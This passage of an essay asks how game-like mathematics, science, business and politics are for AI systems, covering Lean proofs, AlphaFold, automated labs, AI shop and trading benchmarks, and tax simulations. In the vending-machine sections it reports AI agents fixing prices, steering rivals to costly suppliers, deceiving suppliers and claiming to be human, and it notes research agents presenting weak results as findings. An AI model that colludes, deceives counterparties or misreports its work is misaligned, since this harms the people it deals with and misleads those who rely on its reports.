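The proof assistant Lean turns proving a theorem into something close to a board game. The state is the list of statements the player still has to prove, along with the assumptions available. A move applies a rule or an earlier theorem, which may replace one statement with several simpler ones. Lean rejects any move that doesn't follow, and the player wins when the list is empty. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned in Lean by methods like AlphaZero's, solved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated them into Lean.

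Olympiad problems have known answers, but in October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results on open problems. An unreleased model produced the results, which fill 722 manuscripts and form 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems in the evaluation that produced them, and an average result took about three hours of computing. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model fails to solve.

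About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further manuscripts relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

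Lean can easily check a finished proof, but writing the proof in Lean can take a huge amount of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean code. This was mainly because the proof relied on an advanced result that a journal article could cite but that was missing from Lean's library.

A correct Lean proof can also prove the wrong statement, so a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's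 *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution.

Lean cannot check whether a result is important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and considered seven significant, though the other 23 may still be correct. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof.

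Even in algorithm design, success can depend on what people measure. The release includes a new method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. With the method taught in schools, doubling the size of the tables multiplies the work by 8 (2³). The new method would reduce this to about 4.8 (2^2.25). But the exponent describes only how the work grows, and the method may require an enormous amount of work at every size. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice. It is a major advance for theorists who study growth rates, but so far it doesn't help engineers who need shorter running times. AlphaEvolve, the guess-and-check system described earlier, can work with either measure, but a person has to choose which one to use.

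### AlphaFold

Protein structure meets Hassabis's conditions through data instead of an exact simulator. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis cites an estimate that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Biochemists have long believed that it settles into the one with the lowest free energy. A program could in principle find that shape by simulating the physics, but this is too slow for most proteins.

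Biologists had meanwhile determined about 170,000 protein structures by experiment and collected them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind used the archive as an answer key for training AlphaFold. The network receives a protein's amino-acid sequence together with similar sequences from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are often in contact in the folded protein, so comparing the sequences gives clues to its shape. The network predicts where the atoms are, then takes the prediction as a new input and refines it. Training adjusts the network to bring the predicted atoms closer to the measured ones, so the score is the distance from a known answer. AlphaFold could therefore learn the final shapes without simulating how proteins fold.

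The CASP competition tested whether AlphaFold had just memorized the archive. Every two years since 1994, teams have predicted structures that experimenters had not yet made public. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's average error was less than the width of an atom, small enough for experimenters' needs, and the organisers declared the problem solved. DeepMind then predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins in roughly a year.

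Data could replace a simulator here because biologists had already done the experiments, at enormous expense. If each structure took one person only a year, the archive represents 170,000 years of work. The records also avoid the problem with hospital data, where doctors' reasons for prescribing a drug distort comparisons between patients. A protein folds the same way whatever a biologist's reasons for studying it, although the archive overrepresents proteins that are easy to crystallize.

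Hassabis's larger ambition is a virtual cell, a simulation in which researchers could explore ideas much faster than in the laboratory, which they would use only to confirm the results. He says he has had this dream for more than twenty years (Hassabis and Manyika). AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's static shape and AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules interact in pairs, but processes in a cell involve many molecules at once. Biologists also have no record of these processes as thorough as the Protein Data Bank's record of shapes.

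### The A-Lab dispute

Materials scientists can calculate fairly well whether a crystal would be stable, but they usually have to make it to be sure. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described in Nature a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, that made crystalline compounds with little human help. Programs trained on published research suggested recipes for compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and took X-ray measurements. Another program interpreted the X-ray pattern, and if less than half of the sample was the intended compound, the system tried a new recipe. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

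Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Their main objection was that the calculations ignored disorder. The calculations gave each metal in a crystal its own regular positions, but in a real sample two similar metals may occupy the same positions at random. The critics judged that about two thirds of the claimed compounds were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. Ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

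The critics mainly objected to the scoring. The robots did make and measure samples, but a match with the predicted X-ray pattern didn't reliably indicate a new compound. More laboratories using the same test would have produced more doubtful compounds. The simulator of stable crystals also left out the disorder, which suggests why having such a simulator doesn't make materials research a game.

A new compound may also be useless. DeepMind announced in 2023 that a program had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

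### Faster laboratories

Other automated laboratories have avoided the A-Lab's scoring problem by measuring the quantity people want to improve. In 2025 researchers at MIT described CRESt, which combines robots with language models to search for fuel-cell catalysts. Over three months it explored more than 900 mixtures, ran 3,500 electrochemical tests and found an eight-element catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The researchers still call CRESt an assistant and consider human scientists indispensable.

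In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments on making a protein with cell extracts. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. The cost of making the protein fell by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. People prepared the ingredients, loaded the machines and supervised the work, and the result covers only one protein.

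GPT-5 had far fewer trials than game-playing programs get, and it could revise its strategy only a few times. These experiments were also unusually easy to automate, since each fitted into a tiny well on a plastic plate and gave a result quickly.

Many biological questions can't be settled in a lab dish. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, described an AI system called Robin that proposed hypotheses and analysed data while people carried out the experiments. Robin identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. The evidence was that the drug made cells in a dish better at clearing away debris. Only a clinical trial could establish whether it preserves patients' sight.

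In social science, the link between what researchers can test quickly and what they want to know is even weaker. Language models can roughly simulate surveys. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. But someone who says in a survey that a leaflet made them more likely to vote may still not vote.

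### Choosing questions and judging answers

Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and some attracted little attention because they were of little interest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked Bloom to select difficult and important unsolved problems for its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, and he chose 68 of the 652 on his website. He has said of another such list that every mathematician will wonder why some of the entries were included.

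Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A solution had to pass a Lean check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 each, but most of the problems remained unsolved after a total of 172 attempts.

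People and AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 by the end of October, many of them through OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Mathematicians had posed all of these problems, and Bloom picked out the ones worth solving. AI may be starting to pose problems too. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in OpenAI's release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae.

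In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people supply the question and leave the rest to AI. They gave the central question of each of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for NeurIPS, a leading conference.

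The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors gave the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas were much like the authors' own. The agents then dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and presented weak negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

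Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to compare it with. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it was run on one of the questions, but nobody has reported the same test with Astra.

The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. They found many of the faults that the experts later found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A reliable AI reviewer would give research something like a game's score, and agents could practise against it. Kirgis and colleagues caution that reviewers who reject two bad papers might reject good ones as well. Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard either. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the process would have rejected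 about half of the accepted papers.

### Could a system invent Go?

Hassabis proposes a harder test of scientific creativity. He asks whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1910 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, and whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go. He says current systems clearly cannot do the first, and that he would want several inventions on this level before he considered a system a candidate for general intelligence.

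Relativity is the more game-like of the two challenges. Einstein's theory accounted for a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier, so a program could have used the orbit to score its theories. But the score would not have shown that a new theory of gravity was needed. Astronomers had reasonably but wrongly tried to explain the discrepancy by unseen matter near the Sun.

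A computer program has invented a game that people enjoy, even though a game's elegance can't be tested by measurement the way a theory of planetary motion can. In 2007 Ludi, a program written by the computer scientist Cameron Browne, produced Yavalath, in which four in a row wins but three in a row loses. Ludi generated new rules, played each game against itself and measured features such as how often the lead changed. It used people's rankings of existing games to determine which features mattered. Yavalath went on sale, though few people would consider it as good as Go.

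Ludi illustrates an optimist's reply to Hassabis, that a system can learn taste from outcomes as it would any other skill. Hassabis himself makes part of this argument when he describes intuition as knowledge the brain acquires through experience, and says an AI system could in the limit model it. Some direct evidence comes from a 2025 study in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a language model on the results of past AI research, then asked it which of two ideas would do better in published tests. In language research it chose correctly 64% of the time, while human experts managed 49%, no better than chance.

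Those outcomes were benchmark scores, which researchers can obtain in days or weeks. Finding out whether a question was important takes much longer, and a program trained on a quicker substitute, such as citations, might learn to pick fashionable topics. The record also doesn't show what would have come of the questions nobody pursued. The optimist's reply is therefore most convincing for small choices with quick results, such as which experiment to run next. For larger choices there are far fewer examples to learn from, since physics has produced only a handful of theories like general relativity, while AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions from millions of finished games.

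## Business and markets, where opponents react and rules shift

Companies constantly get results, such as sales figures, staff turnover and share prices, but results teach little about a decision if they arrive late or depend mostly on other things. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if it gives people accurate and reliable feedback, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting, where meteorologists have good data and soon find out whether it rained.

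His best example of a wicked one is a hospital doctor in the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) quotes a later definition, under which an environment is kind if people learn in a situation that closely matches the one where they use what they learned. Chess is about as kind as possible by either definition.

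### When to trust experience

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. They explored their differences and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and enough practice with good feedback to learn them.

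The regularities can be statistical, so poker has them even though a good bet may lose. Stock picking probably doesn't, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, traders would already have acted on it and moved the price.

| Activity | Regular patterns | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Very regular | A clear result within hours |
| Pricing everyday goods | Fairly regular until customers or rivals adjust | Sales figures within days |
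| Hiring | Weak | Months or years later, and only about the people hired |
| Company strategy | Few, since cases differ so much | Years later, mixed with luck |

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he stayed confident in each new case. A company usually gets even less feedback on its hiring, because it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Strategy is harder still. Kahneman and Klein note that business books celebrate leaders who followed their instincts, though many of those successes owed more to luck.

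A program can still beat people in an irregular environment, because people are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians judged 861 patients from personality tests. A simple formula fitted to each clinician's own judgments was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it always gave the same answer for the same test results. Software may therefore choose staff better than managers do, even if it doesn't choose them well.

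### Forecasts that change the outcome

The typhoid doctor's predictions changed what they predicted. Economies have a similar property, *reflexivity*, which means that participants change their behaviour in response to predictions or policies about them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this makes models fitted to past data a poor guide to new policies, an argument now called the *Lucas critique*. Past data might show, for example, that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. But if a government then raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect it and raise wages and prices in advance, and the extra jobs disappear. Similarly, if a shop finds that its two annual sales double the day's takings and starts holding one every week, customers learn to wait for the sales.

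Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when the model is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a case Z. The *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ).

Here, the choice of model changes the data, whereas in ordinary machine learning the data distribution stays the same whichever model people use. The natural response is to retrain repeatedly, each time on the data that appeared under the previous version.

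Suppose a website forecasts how many people will visit a restaurant each evening, and people who see a high forecast stay away. If the number of visitors is 100 minus 0.5 times the forecast, a forecast of 50 brings 75 visitors. The website then forecasts 75, and 62.5 come on average. The table compares this with a stronger reaction, in which 1.2 replaces 0.5:

| Evening | Forecast (0.5) | Visitors (0.5) | Forecast (1.2) | Visitors (1.2) |
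|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 75 | 62.5 | 40 | 52 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 52 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 37.6 | 54.9 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 54.9 | 34.1 |

With the weaker reaction, the forecast's distance from 66.7 halves every evening. A forecast of 66.7 brings 66.7 visitors, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*. With the stronger reaction, the stable point is 45.5, but the forecast's distance from it grows by a fifth each evening. The swings widen until the restaurant is full one night and empty the next.

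Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the model changes the data little enough and the error function is smooth and bowl-shaped. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

Smaller corrections can help. If the website moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest result, the forecasts in the stronger case run 50, 45, 45.5 and stay there. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that slow retraining for this reason. Fictitious play similarly stops rock-paper-scissors programs from reacting only to their own latest version, by averaging over earlier ones.

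*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be arbitrarily far from the best available one. Suppose demand for a product averages 10 units whatever the forecast, but high forecasts attract speculators, so that the standard deviation of demand equals the forecast, f. The average squared error is then (10 − f)² + f². Retraining settles on a forecast of 10, with an error of 100. A forecast of 5 would halve the error, but retraining does not reach it because it fits each new forecast to the latest data without accounting for how that forecast will change demand.

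### Opponents who can change the game

Go players also react to each other, and self-play changes the data a program learns from. Programs handle reacting opponents well in Go and poker, so reflexivity alone can't distinguish markets from games.

In Go, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and a program can practise against a copy of itself, which can stand in for any opponent. In business, a program has no copy of a company's customers to practise against. Competitors can buy a supplier, bring a lawsuit or give away a product that others sell, and regulators can ban a practice that was profitable the day before.

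The advertising systems of Meta, which owns Facebook, were learning in an environment whose rules another company could change. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and advertising systems lost much of the data they used to choose whom to target and to measure sales. In February 2022, Meta estimated that the change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion.

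Video games also change, as Dota 2 did while OpenAI was training a program to play it. But the developer supplies the new version, so a program can start practising on it at once, whereas a company has to wait for data about a new market. On most days, though, the rules of business don't change, so a program that adapts within a week can profit from long periods of stability.

### Bids, stock and drivers

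Some business decisions are close to games. When a web page loads, an automatic auction may sell its advertising space in a fraction of a second. The rules are known, each move is a number, and the bidder immediately learns whether it won. In a *second-price auction*, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best policy is to bid exactly what the space is worth, whatever the other bidders do. Estimating that worth is harder, because someone who saw an advertisement and bought the product might have bought it anyway.

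A business can also often calculate the best amount of stock to order. Suppose a bakery pays $1 for each loaf, sells it for $3 and throws away what is left. One more loaf gains $2 if it sells and loses $1 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering if its chance of selling is above one third. The bakery can also test an ordering policy against past demand, because customers seldom know or care how many loaves are in the storeroom. Sales records serve as a simulator, except on days when the bread ran out and nobody recorded how many more customers wanted some.

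Lyft, an American taxi app, tested reinforcement learning on a decision of this kind. It added a method to its program for assigning drivers to passengers, which continually learns how much a driver is likely to earn after ending up in a given place at a given time. Lyft alternated the old and new methods over time in most of its markets for several weeks, because drivers split between the two methods within a city would have competed for the same passengers. Its researchers estimated that the new method let drivers serve millions more passengers a year and brought in more than $30 million of extra annual revenue. That was about 1% of Lyft's revenue in 2021, when it adopted the method everywhere. Lyft could detect such a small improvement because it arranges so many rides, each with a result within the hour.

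### AI agents that run simulated shops

Running a whole business combines these decisions with many less regular ones. *Vending-Bench*, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, puts a language model in charge of a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025) reports some serious failures in the first version. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine, wrote to imaginary executives about a "critical system failure", and tried to close the business.

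The second version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. These averages, rounded to the nearest $100, come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
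| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Progress has been fast. In February 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged just over $8,000. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result, though this is not the score of a person who played. The order of the middle-ranked models is uncertain because each average covers only five or six runs. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Opus 5's average has a margin of $2,094 either way, which is larger than its lead over Grok 4.7.

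A conventional program can be harder to beat than other language models. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of vending machines in which every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents tested did worse than a rule-based stock-control program.

Andon Labs also makes models compete at the same location and lets them email each other. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement and sent its rivals to expensive suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later contest GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The September models did not collude, but Andon Labs found that all three deceived suppliers. For instance, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6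 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

Fixing prices and cheating suppliers can raise a score based only on the money in the bank at the end of the year. In a real market, American firms that agreed to fix prices would be committing a crime, and a cheated supplier could sue or warn others. A balance that depends on these tactics therefore overstates what the model would earn there.

### AI agents that run real shops

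In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the model lost money. Staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable. Because Anthropic made these changes together, it is unclear how much each one helped. The AI shopkeeper still had trouble with rules nobody had listed for it. When an employee complained about theft, it proposed hiring that person as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's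 minimum wage. A related trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom ended in financial ruin after the agent spent its money on items such as a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* says Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made scheduling errors and placed large, unnecessary orders. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found almost random stock and far too many candles. According to Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, the shop had taken only $2,000 by then. One of Andon Labs' founders said Luna could do each task individually but might lack "a strategic element". A few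 weeks of trading at one shop is weak evidence, but his diagnosis fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions. There are many recorded examples of setting a price or advertising a job, while the viability of an idea for a shop depends on the street, the customers and the year.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tests AI models by having them invent businesses and run them with real money. Eight of the ventures it lists, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142. Many human start-ups also lose money at first, so these figures mean little without results from people given the same budget and time.

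### Trading contests

Trading looks more like a game than shopkeeping does, because the moves are simple and the score is money. In the autumn of 2025 a company called Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
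| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that the last-placed model lost 63% of its money. The six models together lost about 30%.

Qwen's gain is weak evidence of skill. Suppose a trader with no skill has daily returns with a standard deviation of 5%, which is plausible for cryptocurrencies bought partly with borrowed money. Over 17 days, the standard deviation is about 5% × √17, or 21%. The best of six such traders would gain about 26% on average, more than Qwen did. The four heavy losses are harder to explain by luck, although the models traded at the same time, so one market movement could have hurt several of them. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant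 Traders*, Nof1 promises more statistical rigour and more controls in later rounds.

Later contests have not produced a consistent ranking. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that a new version of Grok won the next season with an average gain of 12%. It made money in all four of the season's competitions, which is better evidence than one result. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* covers six weeks of live currency trading by ten model families. Qwen was again among the leaders, but DeepSeek, which came second in Nof1's first contest, was among the clear losers.

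Settling the matter would take much longer tests. Suppose a fund beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, which would be outstanding, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting its skill with the same error rates as in the earlier 51% example would take (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/10)², or about 31 years. By then its rivals would probably have copied its methods. Firms that make thousands of small trades a day can learn much faster because luck averages out sooner, which makes their work more like a game.

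### More code, but not more users

Software companies provide the best large-scale evidence of what happens when AI speeds up the more game-like part of a business. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The effects of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrank at each stage:

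| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If C is the amount of code, H is human effort, both start at 1 and both have equal weight, this elasticity gives

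output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Multiplying C by 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26% unless people also did more. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the full model has several stages.

The study was not randomized, so developers may have adopted the tools just as they began to work harder, though Demirer and colleagues found no sign of this in the preceding weeks. They also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data can't distinguish these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use. A developer can run tests to check within minutes whether an app works, but has to release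 it to find out whether anyone wants it.

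## Politics, where the goals and the rules are disputed

A company's owners may disagree about strategy, but most would count a higher profit as a success. Politicians often disagree about what counts as success. If one party judges a housing policy by the number of new homes and another by how much countryside remains, they can accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the policy worked.

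Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called such problems *wicked* and contrasted them with *tame* ones, such as finding a checkmate. They meant something more basic than Hogarth, who later used "wicked" for environments with misleading feedback. In their sense, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, so people who describe it differently look for different solutions. It also has no stopping rule like checkmate, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Every attempt to solve it changes people's lives in ways nobody can undo.

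The allocation of donated kidneys in the United States has all these traits. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the system of the early 2000s considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and ignored urgent cases. A simulation using past waiting lists could estimate who would receive a kidney under each formula, without risk to any patient, but it couldn't determine which result was fairest. After many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it. People can therefore sometimes agree on a score for a wicked problem, though this agreement took 20 years.

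### Three voters and no winner

Voting might seem to provide a score when people disagree. Suppose three councillors rank three uses for a piece of land:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | School | Housing |
| Ben | School | Housing | Park |
| Cara | Housing | Park | School |

Two of the three prefer the park to the school, two prefer the school to housing, and two prefer housing to the park. The majority's preferences form a cycle, like rock-paper-scissors. If the council votes on two options first and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

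The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't fully avoid this kind of difficulty. His result, *Arrow's theorem*, applies to rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Suppose the group ranking must be consistent whatever the voters think, must place one option above another if every voter does, and must order any two options based only on how the voters order those two. The only rule that meets all three conditions is to copy the ranking of one particular voter, a dictator. Majority voting breaks the first condition, as the cycle shows.

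The theorem doesn't establish how often cycles occur, and many groups have a clear favourite. It also applies only to rankings. Voters could instead score each option from 0 to 10, but then whoever combines the scores has to assume that Ana's 8 means as much as Ben's 8, and both voters have a reason to exaggerate.

### A game in which the rules can change

Politicians can also change the rules they work under. A game can include this difficulty. In Nomic, which the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982, a player proposes a rule change on each turn and the players vote on it. They can amend the deliberately dull rule that awards points, and even the rule that players must obey the rules.

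A program could treat the current rules as part of the state and each proposal as an action. If the players wrote their rules in code, the program could have an exact simulator. Rules written in ordinary English are harder to simulate because players can argue about whether a move is legal. Suber's original rules also let a player win by creating a paradox that makes further play impossible.

Disputed goals are a separate difficulty. When Nomic players change how to win, they all pursue the new goal, because they only wanted to win under whatever rules applied. But when a parliament abolishes an inheritance tax, people who thought the tax was fair still think so after losing the vote. The abstract of Suber's *Appendix 3 Nomic* accordingly describes law-making as more than a game, although a game can model how law amends itself.

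### Taxes in a simulated economy

Researchers have tried to make parts of politics more like a game by choosing an objective and building a simulator. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a small simulated world in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Some earn more per house than others. Another program, the planner, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the agents. Each agent learns to maximise its own welfare, which rises with income after tax and falls with work, while the planner learns to maximise the welfare of society.

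The researchers chose two definitions of "the welfare of society". One multiplied productivity by equality, and the other averaged the agents' welfare, giving more weight to those with low incomes. With four agents, the planner's taxes did better than the Saez tax, a leading formula from economic theory, by 12% on the first definition and 8% on the second. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The planner succeeded even though high earners learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another.

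The ranking of conventional taxes depended on the definition. The Saez tax always beat a simplified version of American federal income tax under the second definition, but often lost to it under the first. To see how a ranking can change, suppose one tax gives an output of 100 and an equality score of 0.4, and another gives 80 and 0.6. Multiplying the two numbers gives 40 and 48, so the second tax is better. Someone who cares less about equality might multiply output by the square root of the equality score, which gives about 63 and 62, so the first tax is better.

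Zheng and colleagues describe the planner's tax schedule as neither progressive nor regressive, with the highest rates on middle incomes. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, call it regressive. They report rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for lower incomes, and doubt that such a policy would be politically acceptable. The simulated agents could not emigrate, lobby or vote the planner out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also cautions that the results depend on the definition of welfare and on the absence of behaviour outside the simulation. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy.

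### Letting the players vote

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues let the people affected by a policy judge it. Their program's objective was to win a majority vote, but the researchers still chose majority rule and recruited the voters.

Four people played an investment game for real money. Each round, they received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a referee divided it among them. If the referee shares the fund equally, each coin contributed becomes 1.6 coins but returns only 0.4 to its contributor, so people contribute less and less. In the most unequal version, one player received ten coins a round and the others received two each.

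The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a way of dividing the fund that these simulated players would vote for. New players tried the AI's method and a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to use again:

| Rival method | Votes for the AI's method |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
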